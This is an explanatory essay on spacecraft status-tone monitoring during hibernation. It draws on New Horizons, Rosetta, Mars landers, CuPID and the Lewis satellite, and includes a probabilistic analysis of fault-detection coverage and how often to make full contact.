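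The interval between telemetry sessions grew more slowly than planned. Radiation restarted the main computer on 12 November 2007, and a glitch on its power line restarted it again four days later. The team postponed hibernation and checked the craft's data three or four times a week while investigating the restarts. The long hibernation planned for 23 December did not begin until 21 February 2008. Even then, telemetry came on most Thursdays rather than once a month. In June 2008 the team moved to every second Thursday, aiming to go monthly in 2009. But it was still collecting telemetry every second Thursday in September 2009, according to an update by Stern that Cowing (2013) reproduced in *Mission to Pluto*. The interval had reached about a month by 2017, as *Nap time for New Horizons* (2017) reports.

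The table shows how each step changed antenna time, assuming passes stayed at their August 2008 lengths of 1.5 hours for a tone and eight hours for telemetry.

| Period | Tones | Telemetry during hibernation | Antenna hours per four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2008 | Weekly | Most weeks | Up to 38 |
| June 2008 to September 2009 | Weekly | Every two weeks | 22 |
| 2017 | Weekly | About monthly | 14 |
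| 2025–26 | Weekly | Apparently none | 6 |

The evidence for the last row is indirect. NASA's 2025 announcement mentions a weekly tone but no telemetry sessions, and in 2026 NASA stated that operators do not retrieve data while the craft hibernates. The 2026 statement could be a loose description for the public that refers only to science data. Only its claim about data differs from Stern's 2007 plan, which also ruled out sending commands during hibernation but included monthly telemetry.

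Hersman and colleagues found that New Horizons can keep in contact with Earth for about 100 days a year without turning, and they proposed that it hibernate for the other 265. The smaller dish has a wider beam, which makes a tone possible outside the 100 days, but ordinary telemetry would need the main dish. Monthly telemetry sessions through a 321-day hibernation would probably have required extra turns, which the plan was meant to avoid.

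If the monthly sessions did stop, the longest gap in engineering data has grown from about a month to most of a year. In spring 2008 the team could compare each green tone with telemetry from the same week, and they matched, but in 2026 it had to wait until June for any comparison. The craft was in good health then. It had also been in good health after a five-month hibernation in 2017, when NASA's *Hibernation Over, New Horizons Continues Its Kuiper Belt Cruise* reported that all systems were coming back on as expected.

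### Seven tones or eight

Accounts differ on how many messages New Horizons can send. Science@NASA counted eight, seven of them red. Stern (2017) wrote in *No Sleeping Back on Earth!* of seven possible tones, from green to "various shades of 'red'".

The radio has eight settings, which is compatible with two explanations of Stern's figure. The mission may have left one setting unassigned, which would give one green tone and six red ones, or the figure may count only the red tones, with green added to the list by mistake. The difference matters little on a Monday, when operators mainly need to know whether the tone is green, but it would matter to anyone trying to work out how much they can learn about a fault from a red tone.

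### Six red beacons

New Horizons spent 1,873 days in hibernation before the Pluto flyby, according to the Southwest Research Institute (2014). This time was divided into 18 periods of 36 to 202 days, so the total evidently leaves out the two-week hibernation of June 2007. The 1,873 days were 58% of the time since launch and 69% of the time since the first hibernation, though the institute describes them as two-thirds of the flight.

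Those 1,873 days are about 268 weeks, slightly more than the "about 250" that Stern gives. Bowman counts six red beacons over the same years, or one every 45 weeks. She also counts four safe modes, the last in July 2015, when the main computer became overloaded and the backup took over. At the earlier rate of red beacons, a hibernation as long as the latest one, 46 weeks, would include about one on average and none roughly one time in three.

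Bowman does not say what caused each of the six. Only the red beacon of Monday 7 July 2008 has a detailed public account, in a column by Stern in SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizons Mission* (2008). The previous week's tone had been green, so the fault was anything from a few minutes to seven days old. The operations team contacted the craft that evening and downloaded diagnostic telemetry the next day. By the middle of the week, the team knew that the main computer had got stuck in a software loop and reset itself. On Friday 11 July the engineers judged it safe to continue, and the craft went back into hibernation.

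The tone therefore worked as intended, getting people to look at the data within a day, and four days later the craft was hibernating again. Most of the work came after the tone, because the red beacon indicated only that something significant had gone wrong. The explanation came from the telemetry. Three weeks later, engineers were still running test versions of the computer on the ground, trying to reproduce the failure and find out why the computer had become stuck.

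Computer resets may also explain several of the other red beacons. Hersman and colleagues report about one reset a year in flight, ten times the rate predicted before launch. Engineers traced some to a coding error and corrected it. Radiation causes others. The memory can correct one wrong bit in a location but not two, so the processor restarts when the memory detects two. At one reset a year, about five would have fallen within the 1,873 days of hibernation. If each produced a red beacon, as the one in July 2008 did, they would account for most of the six.

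An earlier reset occurred on 19 March 2007, before the first hibernation, when a double-bit error restarted the computer and put the craft into safe mode. An antenna happened to be in contact at that moment, so the ground team watched it happen, which SpaceNews described as "an amazing stroke of luck". During hibernation, with weekly beacons, the team would have learned of the reset three and a half days later on average.

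The growing distance has also slowed the response. In July 2008 a command and its reply took about three hours. Now a team that sent a command as soon as it detected a red tone would wait nearly 18 hours for the first measurement, and would need an antenna both to send the command and to receive the reply.

### Fault protection for a weaker power supply

Engineers have revised the onboard rules throughout the mission, and wake-ups were the natural time for this work. In 2008 they prepared new flight software, including fault protection, that fixed several dozen minor bugs. SpaceRef's *NASA New Horizons* (2009) reports another correction to the fault-protection software during a ten-day wake-up that November, and Stern (2013), in *New Horizons*, mentions a further update in the summer of 2013.

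The current version dates from the summer of 2025. NASA says it is adapted to operating farther from the Sun than the designers intended, with less power and longer signal times, but does not list the rules that changed. New Horizons runs on heat from decaying plutonium, and its generator loses about 3.2 watts of output a year. Engineers expected it to supply 202 watts during the Pluto flyby, so by 2026 its output should have fallen to roughly 165 watts.

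Responding to a fault can take more power than most things the craft does. The safe mode in which it points its antenna at Earth draws up to 158 watts, including a reserve for brief surges, because it needs a star tracker, the guidance computer, a transmitter and heaters for 12 thrusters. At its present rate of decline, the generator's output would fall below that in about two years. If the fault-protection software still used this safe mode then, it would respond to a fault by switching on more equipment than the generator could power.

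In 2023, Hersman and colleagues estimated that the unmodified craft needs at least 150 watts, which its generator should supply until the early 2030s, when the craft will be about 82 times as far from the Sun as Earth is. They proposed heating only two thrusters at a time and switching off some equipment, which would let the craft control its direction with about 110 watts. If it also received new guidance and fault-protection software, they expected control to remain possible until about 2050. The 2025 software may include some of these changes.

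Signal time also affects the rules, because any response that stabilises the craft and then waits for instructions has to keep it safe for at least 18 hours, twice as long as at Pluto, and longer if no antenna is free.

### What hibernation saved

Reduced wear is the easiest saving to measure. By 2022 New Horizons had been in flight for nearly 150,000 hours, but its two gyroscope units had run for only about 30,000 hours between them. The units have a limited life, and engineers had picked them before launch for their predicted endurance. The saving comes from spinning flight, since the gyroscopes can be off whenever the craft spins, whether or not it is hibernating. The tone helped by letting the team leave the craft spinning for months.

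The antenna time that beacons save depends on the schedule they are compared with. At 1.5 hours each, the 46 tones of 2025–26 would have used 69 antenna-hours, while a weekly eight-hour telemetry pass would have used 368. The difference of about 300 hours is 4% of one antenna's time over the period, which is useful to an overbooked network but small compared with its shortage. The table above shows that nearly all the saving came from dropping telemetry sessions. In the summer of 2008, telemetry still took 16 of the 22 antenna-hours used every four weeks, so listening to the hibernating craft took more time than the phrase "weekly beacon" suggests.

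Staffing fell less than the designers had planned. The plan before launch was to cut mission operations to the equivalent of about three full-time people two years after the 2007 Jupiter flyby, then rebuild the team about 14 months before Pluto. Experience at Jupiter led the team to change this plan, because new people would have had only about six months to develop the Pluto flyby commands before the next stage of planning began. The mission found money for about four more positions, which raised the minimum to about seven. At its busiest, the team had about 20 people.

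Those extra people used the quiet periods to plan the Pluto flyby. Detailed work on the most critical commands began in early 2008, seven years ahead, and Bowman writes that these development periods coincided with hibernation. The team built 20 versions of the main nine-day command set. The first full version was ready except for a few details by December 2009. Stern put the team at about a tenth the size of the one that planned Voyager's flybys of Uranus and Neptune. The team rehearsed the busiest 22 hours on the spacecraft itself in 2012 and nearly all nine days in 2013. In 2017 and 2018 it used hibernation in the same way to plan the flyby of Arrokoth, a small icy body that New Horizons passed on 1 January 2019.

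The labour that the tones saved went mostly into other work on the same mission. That work also helped with a problem Swartwout and Kitts had foreseen in 1996, that engineers who no longer read routine data would lose their feel for the spacecraft. Some New Horizons flight controllers spent only a tenth of their time on the mission during cruise, and Bowman reports that they had little or nothing to relearn when they returned full time. The team also practised on two spacecraft simulators and in exercises of about four hours, where participants received cards describing a fault. A card might also tell an experienced controller to pretend to be on holiday without internet, so that the backup staff had to manage alone.

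### Why few missions followed

Deep Space 1's engineers expected later missions to use beacon monitoring, and in the late 1990s four planned missions were candidates. NASA cancelled Space Technology 4, a comet lander, in 1999, stopped work on Pluto-Kuiper Express in 2000 because of rising costs, and dropped the Europa orbiter in 2002. In January 2001 NASA opened a competition for a new Pluto mission, which New Horizons won. New Horizons used beacon monitoring on its way to Pluto, although it came from a different laboratory than Deep Space 1.

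The fourth mission was a solar probe. NASA shelved the original design but launched a successor in 2018, Parker Solar Probe, which uses status tones. The Applied Physics Laboratory built and operates both Parker and New Horizons. Parker made its closest pass by the Sun on 24 December 2024, during several days without contact. Two days later, controllers received a tone indicating that it had survived in good health, and detailed telemetry followed at the start of January. Parker sent another status tone after its next pass, in March 2025.

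Parker uses tones for a different reason from New Horizons. Close to the Sun, it must keep its heat shield facing the heat, which prevents it from using its main dish for ordinary telemetry for days at a time. New Horizons could have sent telemetry every week on the way to Pluto, but its operators chose tones to save antenna time. That choice makes sense only for a craft with little to do for years, and few missions have a cruise like that. A probe bound for Mars arrives within a year and then has science data to send on most days, so its operators receive engineering telemetry along with that data.

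Projects also have little incentive to use beacons. The network charges NASA's own missions only a nominal fee, so a project that gives up telemetry passes accepts the risk itself while the freed hours go to others. A tone is of little use, moreover, unless the craft can look after itself. New Horizons needed most of that ability anyway, to finish its observations at Pluto without help from Earth. A mission that did not need it would have to pay extra for the onboard rules, and the experience of 2007 to 2009 suggests that its engineers would still want frequent telemetry for the first two years or more.

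The proposal by Sanchez Net and colleagues to assign antennas on request might change this, because a project that used tones would get quicker access to an antenna in return.

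## What silence means to the ground

New Horizons sends a tone every Monday whether or not anything is wrong, so a missing tone means that something has gone wrong, although not necessarily on the spacecraft. If a craft transmits only when it needs help, its operators cannot tell from silence whether it is healthy or a fault has left it unable to transmit.

### Why a tone may not arrive

The Deep Space 1 team listed "no tone" alongside the four messages its craft could send. DeCoste and colleagues give three explanations for it: the beacon mode was not running, the antenna was not pointing at Earth, or a fault had prevented the transmission. Only the last necessarily means something has gone wrong. The antenna, for example, might point away from Earth after a fault or during a planned photography session.

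These explanations cover only the spacecraft. The 1999 trials showed how many other things can lose a tone, most of them on the ground.

| Cause | How operators could identify it |
|---|---|
| High winds or a computer failure at the antenna | Station log |
| Station not ready in time (one set-up needed 45 minutes instead of 30) | Station log |
| Project cancelled the tone because the craft was busy | Command schedule |
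| Craft transmitted before it rose above the station's horizon | Command schedule, corrected for clock errors |
| Detector searched the wrong frequencies | Record a wider band |
| Signal too faint, or drifting too fast to detect | Listen for longer, or after the craft's temperature settles |
| Craft's antenna pointing away from Earth | Command schedule; listen again after the next planned turn |
| Fault in the craft's transmitter, power supply or computer | Send a command and wait for a response |

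The craft was healthy in every case that DeCoste and colleagues describe.

### A help signal for the SIRTF telescope

DeCoste and colleagues also describe a beacon plan for SIRTF, an infrared telescope that NASA launched in 2003 and renamed Spitzer. The telescope was to follow Earth around the Sun and make contact every 12 hours. Its managers also wanted a station to listen every two hours. At those times the telescope would normally be observing and transmitting nothing. After a fault, it would turn towards Earth and transmit a plain carrier, so the ground would learn of the fault within two hours instead of 12.

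The plan required no changes to the telescope's hardware, because SIRTF's radio could not produce status tones but a help signal needed only a carrier. Silence also saved observing time. A regular signal every two hours would have required ten turns towards Earth each day in addition to the two for telemetry. If each turn, transmission and return had taken half an hour, the telescope would have lost five hours of observing a day.

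DeCoste and colleagues point out that when a station heard nothing, nobody could tell whether the telescope was fine or had a fault that stopped it from transmitting.

The 12-hourly contacts would have limited the harm, because a telescope that could not transmit would have missed the next one. Suppose one fault in ten left the telescope unable to transmit. The ground would have learned of those faults after six hours on average and of the rest after one hour. The overall average would have been 1.5 hours, compared with six hours without the help signal. Using the signal to replace regular contact would be much riskier. With telemetry only once a month, a craft could be dead for weeks before anyone suspected it.

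Once Spitzer was in service, its engineers relied mainly on trends in its telemetry and treated onboard fault detection as a last resort.

### What a missed tone is worth

An example with invented figures shows how much the choice of signal matters. Suppose there is a 0.4% chance that a fault has silenced a vehicle, and that the ground misses 5% of the tones a working vehicle sends.

Suppose 40 of 10,000 such vehicles, each due to send a regular tone, are silenced. The other 9,960 transmit, but the ground misses 498 of them, so it receives no tone from 538 vehicles. Of these, 40, or about 7%, are silenced. After one missed tone, a problem on the ground is still the more likely explanation, but the chance that the vehicle is silenced has risen almost 19-fold.

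If stations listen to those 538 vehicles again, and the misses are independent, they would miss only about 25 of the 498 working ones. The 40 silenced vehicles would then make up about 62% of those still unheard.

With a help-only signal, the ground hears nothing from either the 40 silenced vehicles or the healthy ones. Suppose 200 others have faults and are calling for help, and the ground hears 190 of them. That leaves 9,810 vehicles unheard, of which only 0.41% are silenced. Listening again barely changes this percentage, because it can only pick up the 10 callers that the ground missed.

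Silence adds almost no evidence that anything is wrong, however long it lasts, but new faults can occur in the meantime. If faults silenced another 0.4% of working vehicles each week, about 19% would be silenced after a year, and the ground could not tell which. Regular tones keep this uncertainty from building up. Even if the detector reports a tone 1% of the time when there is none, only about four in 100,000 vehicles whose tone seemed to arrive would be silenced.

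The 62% figure depends on the two misses being independent, which they may not be. Deep Space 1's frequency error, for example, lasted for weeks, so an automatic detector searching the same 2-kilohertz band each time would have missed every tone. The table shows what happens if a lasting cause like this accounts for 2 of the 5 percentage points of missed tones.

| Sessions without a tone | Chance of a silenced vehicle: regular signal, independent misses | Regular signal, some misses with a lasting cause | Help-only signal |
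|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 7% | 7% | 0.4% |
| 2 | 62% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 97% | 17% | 0.4% |

If the cause persists, the figure levels off at about 17% however often the ground listens. Operators would do better to change something between sessions, for example by using another station, making a new frequency prediction or recording a wider band.

A mission with regular tones also needs a plan for false alarms. At a 5% miss rate, the ground would miss two or three of 46 weekly tones from a healthy craft in hibernation. Each miss would justify another listening session, but not yet declaring an emergency.

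### Rosetta's 31 months without a signal

Early in the cruise of Rosetta, the European Space Agency's comet probe launched in 2004, the team reduced regular contact to once a week and planned to go down to once a month. Then in August 2005 a thruster problem unexpectedly changed the craft's speed, and in September charged particles from a solar eruption blinded its star trackers. Both problems occurred between contacts, and the team only just managed to recover quickly, according to *Rosetta* (Ferri, 2016), an account by the agency's head of mission operations. The team dropped the monthly plan, kept contact at least weekly for the rest of the cruise and added checks to the onboard software.

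Rosetta could not make weekly contact on the most distant part of its route. Its solar panels could not supply enough power that far from the Sun to recover from a fault, so the team put the craft into hibernation with its transmitter off. Ferri considers two and a half years out of contact the worst thing a mission controller can face. New Horizons, which had a plutonium generator, could send a weekly tone. Even if Rosetta had managed an occasional tone, the ground could probably have done little about one that signaled a fault, because the craft lacked the power to recover.

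When Rosetta entered hibernation on 8 June 2011, silence was the expected sign of success. ESA's mission status report *No. 157* (2011) had set out the rule beforehand. Stations would listen for a week in case several failures had interrupted the entry, and if they heard nothing, the team would declare the craft in hibernation.

Before the transmitter went off, controllers learned a lot from signal strength alone, as they explained in ESA's *No. 158* (2011). When the craft began to spin, its signal became a very faint pulse, which a 70-metre dish in Canberra detected. About 50 minutes later, software on board re-aimed the main antenna to match the actual spin axis, and the signal returned to full strength. A failed onboard check would have triggered safe mode, so the strong signal showed that the checks had passed. To confirm that the craft was still receiving commands, controllers had it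 switch its telemetry on and off twice and watched the signal strength change.

Controllers sent the final command at 12:57:40 UTC and received the last pulse at 14:12:00. The signals took about 62 minutes to travel there and back, so the craft took roughly 12 minutes to carry out the command. Stations then heard nothing for six days. The silence made an interrupted entry very unlikely, but a craft that had died after switching off its transmitter would have been just as silent.

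Rosetta's computer rebooted in 2012 after background programs gradually filled its memory, and nobody on the ground knew. A similar reset on New Horizons in July 2008 had produced a red beacon within a week.

A timer started Rosetta's wake-up at 10:00 UTC on 20 January 2014. The craft had to warm up its equipment, stop spinning, find the stars and turn its antenna to Earth before it could send a signal. In a second article, Ferri writes that the team at the control centre in Germany expected the signal between 18:30 and 19:30 local time, allowing for uncertainty in the automatic steps and for clock drift since 2011. At 19:18 a small bump appeared on the displays of two 70-metre antennas, one in California and one in Australia. Because it appeared at both stations, a fault in one receiver was an unlikely explanation.

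ESA reported the next day that the signal had come 18 minutes later than hoped, though well within expectations. The computer had rebooted again at the start of the wake-up sequence. The craft was otherwise in good condition, and its solar panels were producing about as much power as before hibernation.

The silence became more worrying as the window passed. Suppose Rosetta had a 5% chance of being dead before the window opened, and a healthy craft was equally likely to call at any time in the hour. By 19:18 a healthy craft would have had an 80% chance of having called, so continued silence would have raised the chance that Rosetta was dead to 21%. But the window depended on assumptions about the craft. Another reboot with the same delay would have pushed the signal to 19:36, after the window had closed, so a healthy craft would have looked dead.

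In 2016 the team chose not to put Rosetta through another hibernation. The spacecraft was moving away from the Sun again, and a longer mission would have required an even longer hibernation, farther out. Ferri lists the risks of that hibernation, along with ageing equipment and dwindling fuel, among the reasons for ending the mission. On 30 September controllers brought Rosetta down onto its comet.

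### Tones from Mars landings

Radio signals take minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, so the ground cannot help a craft during its few minutes of descent. Signals sent on the way down are mainly useful for finding out afterwards what happened.

On 3 December 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander turned into position to enter the atmosphere, which broke contact as planned. Its next signal was due after touchdown. NASA never heard from it again, or from two small probes that were to separate from it and hit the ground on their own.

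Investigators therefore had to work from designs and ground tests. A JPL review board concluded in March 2000 that the most probable cause was a false signal from the lander's legs. The jolt of the legs unfolding could trip the touchdown sensors. The software would have stored this signal and shut down the engines when it began checking for touchdown, about 40 metres up. The lander would then have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of 2.4. But the board could not rule out a failed heat shield, a loss of control or a landing on ground that was too rough. It considered the lack of descent signals defensible for a single project trying to save money, but not for a programme that had to land on Mars again.

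The British lander Beagle 2, which had no way to transmit during its descent, disappeared in December 2003. In 2015, researchers identified it in images from orbit, sitting on the surface with its solar panels only partly unfolded. It had survived the landing, but the folded panels probably covered its antenna.

By then NASA had changed its approach. The rovers Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in January 2004, transmitted during descent. Their signals to Earth were too weak and changed frequency too abruptly for ordinary telemetry, so each craft sent a series of ten-second tones, chosen from more than a hundred, to report steps such as the opening of the parachute. A six-minute descent had room for about 36 tones. Curiosity in 2012 and Perseverance in 2021 also sent tones to Earth, and relayed telemetry through orbiters. JPL (2025) now includes communication during critical events in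 its design principles for both missions and flight operations.

The tones in such a signal give engineers a timeline of what the software did, accurate to about ten seconds. The signal's changing frequency shows how the craft's speed changed, so engineers can see the jerk of an opening parachute even if they can't read the tone.

Tones from Mars Polar Lander could have shown whether its heat shield had held and its parachute had opened, which would have ruled out several of the causes of failure the board was considering. They might not have proved the theory that the engines shut down early, because the fall from 40 metres would have lasted little more than two seconds, much shorter than a single tone.

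The rovers that sent tones all landed safely, so nobody has had to use the tones to explain a loss. The nearest comparison is Schiaparelli, a European test lander that crashed on Mars in October 2016 after sending telemetry to an orbiter on the way down. Investigators found that a rotation sensor had stuck at its maximum reading for about a second, so the computer calculated that the lander was below ground level. It then released the parachute while the lander was still almost 4 kilometres up. Tones might have shown that the parachute came off too early, but not that a sensor caused it.

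Spirit had a similar problem less than three weeks after landing. Controllers were receiving a tone but no data, and CNN (2004) reported that the tone indicated trouble but that they could not easily tell from it what was wrong. Engineers traced the problem to the rover's file storage only after they recovered data.

### A small satellite that had to wait for a command

CuPID, a satellite built by a team led from Boston University, was designed to photograph X-rays from the edge of Earth's magnetic field. It reached orbit on 27 September 2021, but the team never made contact with it. Atz, Walsh and O'Brien (2023), in *On-orbit No-contact Anomaly Debug Procedure for the CuPID Cubesat*, explain that the satellite's radio licence did not allow a beacon. CuPID could transmit only after receiving a command, so a failure in either direction of the link could explain the silence.

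At first the team did not know where to point its antenna, because other satellites had launched on the same rocket and any of six objects might have been CuPID. The team took about a week to identify it. With a beacon, they could have listened to each object in turn and picked the one with the strongest signal.

The team then worked through possible faults:

- **Weak reception.** The team raised its transmitting power to 20 times the design level, and also tried a 30-metre dish at NASA's Wallops site in Virginia. CuPID did not respond.
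- **Badly timed restarts.** CuPID reset its radio every six hours, and restarted completely after 12 hours without a command. Its orbit took almost exactly 90 minutes, so these resets could keep coinciding with passes over Boston, and a low battery could also have shut it down for longer. The team took a portable station to Alaska, where it could try seven passes in a row, but still got no response.
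- **Fast spinning.** CuPID could not receive commands if it turned faster than 10 degrees a second. Telescopes on the ground could not measure its spin, because the satellite was too small.
- **A stowed antenna.** The software tried to unfold the antenna only once. Ground tests suggested that the radio would work even with the antenna folded.

The best clue came from tests of spare radios of the same type. Their background noise was unstable and at times up to 10,000 times its lowest level, enough to drown out commands. Atz and colleagues conclude that a radio fault was the most likely cause but could not confirm it on the satellite.

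Montana State University's IT-SPINS had the same type of radio and attitude-control unit as CuPID, and its radio also did not accept commands. However, IT-SPINS had a beacon that sent health data, so its team knew that the satellite was working and that its control system was making it spin faster instead of slowing it down. The beacon did not restore control, but it gave the team a diagnosis that CuPID's builders could not reach in more than a year of investigation.

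Atz and colleagues now consider a beacon essential for a satellite built mostly by students. They also recommend programming the satellite to try more recovery steps when no commands arrive, such as unfolding the antenna again or switching the radio link back to its default speed.

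## Faults the onboard rules do not cover

A green tone shows that the transmitter works and that no onboard rule has detected a fault. The tone can stay green despite a fault because the vehicle has no sensor for the affected quantity, because it has the sensor but no rule that recognises the fault, or because a reading changes so slowly that it stays within its limits for months.

### A spin that no sensor measured

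NASA lost Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite built and operated by TRW, in August 1997, three days after launch. Lewis did not use status tones, but its operators trusted the onboard software much as beacon operators do. Its safe mode was supposed to keep its solar panels facing the Sun for at least 72 hours without help.

The Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board (1998) traced the loss of Lewis to a gap in its safe mode, which did not measure rotation about the axis pointing at the Sun. The safe mode fired thrusters to hold that axis in place, and its single gyroscope sensed rotation only about the other two. The designers thought they didn't need the third measurement. Panels facing the Sun receive the same light however fast the craft turns about that axis, so the power readings would also have looked normal.

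However, Lewis pointed its intermediate axis at the Sun, and rotation about that axis was unstable. An object spins steadily about the axes on which it is hardest and easiest to turn, but not about the one in between. This is why a book tossed end over end also starts to twist.

A slight imbalance between the thrusters probably started Lewis's spin. The motion then spread to the axes that the gyroscope could sense, and the thrusters fired repeatedly to correct it. To save fuel and prevent a runaway spin, an onboard rule shut off the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in about a minute, and this rule did trigger. The backup processor took over and soon shut off its own thrusters as well. With no control left, the spacecraft turned until its panels were nearly edge-on to the Sun, and its battery drained.

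Nobody was on duty when the final fault occurred, because TRW had saved money by using one crew, which rested every night. The day before, the crew had found Lewis out of control, with its battery 43% discharged. They restored safe mode, watched the craft for four hours, saw a full battery and went off duty. The board says they were away for about nine hours in one place and 12 in others. Twelve fits its timeline better, because the final fault came about four hours after a seven-hour gap in ground-station coverage. Stations could have received a signal by then, but no crew was there to see it.

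When the crew returned, the battery was 72% discharged. By the next contact, which lasted about five minutes, it was 82% discharged. The crew sent three commands to fire the thrusters but addressed two of them wrongly, and Lewis carried out only the first. They never regained contact, and the satellite fell into the atmosphere on 28 September.

A red tone might not have helped, because whenever Lewis switched processors by itself, it cleared the settings that turned its transmitter on and stayed silent until the ground reloaded them. The ground could have learned of the trouble only by listening for a regular signal and noticing that it was missing.

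TRW had tested the safe mode, but without the thruster imbalance that caused the failure. Engineers simulated twice the required 72 hours using software from an earlier satellite. That satellite measured rotation about all three axes and pointed a stable axis at the Sun. The engineers also assumed no initial spin and a higher orbit with less air drag. When they added the thruster imbalance after the spacecraft was lost, the simulated craft failed in the same way. Engineers on a similar commercial satellite had found the instability in their own analysis and used more than one gyroscope in safe mode.

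More telemetry would not have shown the spin directly either. The crew had four hours of safe-mode readings and saw nothing wrong. When nobody measures a quantity, even people reading all the data can notice a fault in it only through its effects on something else.

### Faults with a sensor but no rule

Engineers set limits for only some of a craft's measurements. Each of the two GRACE Follow-On satellites, which map Earth's gravity, has about 80,000 measurements, according to Helmsauer and colleagues. Deep Space 1's beacon software monitored 76.

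Even when a measurement has limits, they can miss a fault if the reading is within its normal range but wrong for that moment. *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding* (Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues, 2018) describes 105 anomalies that were visible in telemetry, taken from incident reports for two NASA missions, the SMAP satellite and the Mars rover Curiosity. Well-set limits would probably have caught 62 of them (59%). The other 43 stood out only when compared with the readings or commands around them.

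The 59% is an estimate of what good limits could achieve. The missions did not record how many faults their alarms caught or missed, so the alarms' actual coverage is unknown. The count also leaves out any fault that left no trace in the telemetry, as the early spin on Lewis would have.

Hundman and colleagues then tested a learned detector. For each measurement, a neural network predicted the next value from recent values and the commands sent to the craft, and the software flagged unusually large errors. It found 84 of the 105 anomalies, with about 12 false alarms. Without a step that discarded marginal detections, it found 89, but with about 93 false alarms. Removing that step would add even more false alarms in continuous monitoring, because the team tested only a few days of data around each anomaly.

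Software that flagged everything unusual could raise mostly false alarms. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) uses data from two European Space Agency missions in which experts have marked both faults and rare but harmless events. One mission has 31 faults and 613 harmless events, so if software flagged them all, about one flag in 21 would be a fault.

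Ordinary limits already produce many false alarms. *MTV* (2021), which presents a tool for reviewing satellite data, describes an operator with about 37,000 signals per spacecraft. The operator's team received about 20 alarms a day, most of them false, and could usually resolve them within a few hours. On a beacon mission, alarms at that rate would leave the tone almost permanently red. Engineers would have to loosen the limits or drop some of them, which would reduce coverage.

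### Slow changes inside the limits

In mid-May 2009 a thermostat on XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope, began to fail. Martínez Heras and Donati (2014) report in *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection* that its upper switching temperature fell towards the lower one, so the temperature varied less than before. No alarm could respond to readings moving away from the upper limit. At one point the temperature dropped to almost 22 degrees, still inside the limits, and nobody noticed. On 13 July it reached 21.25 degrees and set off an alarm, two months after the trouble began.

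Martínez Heras and Donati later ran their own detector on the same data. It summarised each 48-hour orbit by a measurement's average, spread, maximum and minimum, and compared these with orbits from January to March. It flagged the thermostat about two months before the alarm. Similarly, according to JPL (2020), its engineers ran their detector on data from about two months before SMAP's radar failed, and it picked out many of the oddities that reviewers found only after the failure. Both teams knew there was a fault to find, so these tests give little indication of how often the detectors would have raised false alarms.

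People sometimes catch these faults without software. In spring 2010, friction began to rise in one of the reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn a spacecraft, on the European probe Venus Express. The readings approached the upper limit without crossing it, and engineers noticed because they were already monitoring the wheels closely. A beacon mission gives up most of that monitoring.

### How the risk grows over green weeks

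Coverage is the share of possible faults that the onboard rules would recognise, weighted by how likely each fault is. The following calculation uses invented figures to show why coverage matters.

Suppose a vehicle has a 2% chance of developing a fault in any week, and its rules have 90% coverage. Over 10,000 weeks, faults occur in 200. The rules detect 180 of these and turn the tone red. The other 9,820 weeks are green, but 20 of them have an undetected fault. After one green week, the chance of an unreported fault is 20 in 9,820, or about 0.2%.

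In general, with weekly fault probability p and coverage c, the chance for one green week is:

r = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

The top line is the chance of a fault that the rules miss, and the bottom line is the chance of a green tone. After n green weeks, the vehicle is free of unreported faults only if none of the weeks brought one, so the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With these figures, the chance that the vehicle has a fault the rules can't recognise is about 9% after 46 green weeks, the length of New Horizons' latest hibernation. Each green tone makes a fault they can recognise less likely, but gives no evidence about the others, which accumulate until someone looks at the data.

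The formula assumes that the weekly risk stays constant, that an unreported fault lasts, and that it never triggers a rule later. XMM-Newton's thermostat fault did eventually trigger a rule. If every missed fault triggered one within nine weeks, the chance of having an unreported fault would level off at just under 2%, though operators would learn of each fault up to nine weeks late.

The 2% weekly risk is close to the rate on New Horizons, for which Bowman reports six red beacons over about 268 weeks of hibernation, or 2.2% a week. But that rate includes only the faults that the onboard rules recognised, and the number of other faults cannot be inferred from the tones.

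A healthy wake-up is only weak evidence of good coverage. NASA reported New Horizons in good health in June 2026, after 46 green weeks. If faults occur in 2% of weeks, a craft whose onboard rules cover 90% of them would have a 91% chance of that outcome, and one whose rules cover only 59% would still have a 68% chance. Telling the two apart would take many more wake-ups.

### How often to make full contact

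Regular full contact limits the build-up, because engineers can look for faults that the rules missed. To keep the chance of an unreported fault below a chosen level T, the number of weeks between contacts must satisfy:

n < ln(1 − T) / ln(1 − r)

With r at 0.204% and a level of 2%, the result is 9.9, so contact every nine weeks is enough. The chance just before each contact is then 1.8%, and waiting a tenth week would raise it to 2.02%.

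The table repeats the calculation for other levels of coverage, all with a weekly fault risk of 2%. The 80% row uses the share of anomalies that Hundman and colleagues' detector found, and the 59% row uses the share that good limits would probably catch. The last column gives the number of eight-hour telemetry sessions during a 46-week hibernation.

| Coverage | Chance of an unreported fault after 46 green weeks | Weeks between contacts to stay under 2% | Antenna hours for the contacts |
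|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.9% | 99 | None |
| 90% | 9% | 9 | 40 |
| 80% | 17% | 4 | 88 |
| 59% | 32% | 2 | 176 |

At 90% coverage, the five sessions would add 40 antenna hours to the 69 needed for weekly tones. The total of 109 hours is less than a third of the 368 that weekly telemetry would take. At 59% coverage, tones and fortnightly sessions would take 245 hours, still less than weekly telemetry. A craft like New Horizons might also have to use propellant to turn its main antenna to Earth. New Horizons' monthly sessions in 2017 would have kept the chance to 0.8% at 90% coverage, but 3.3% at 59%.

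Coverage has a large effect on the interval, but engineers know it less well than any other figure. A mission can't measure it by counting alarms. It could inject simulated faults before launch, but engineers tend to simulate the faults they have already thought of, a weakness the Lewis simulation shows. When in doubt, a mission should therefore assume low coverage and make contact often, at least until several full contacts have turned up nothing new.

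The calculation also assumes that engineers find every missed fault at the next contact, but XMM-Newton's team had the thermostat readings for two months without noticing the change. If each contact revealed only half of the hidden faults, the chance of a hidden fault just before a contact would rise to about 3.6%. The craft has already checked that readings are within their limits, so the session has to include more than that check. Engineers would learn more by comparing readings with those from earlier contacts and by looking at measurements that have no limits.

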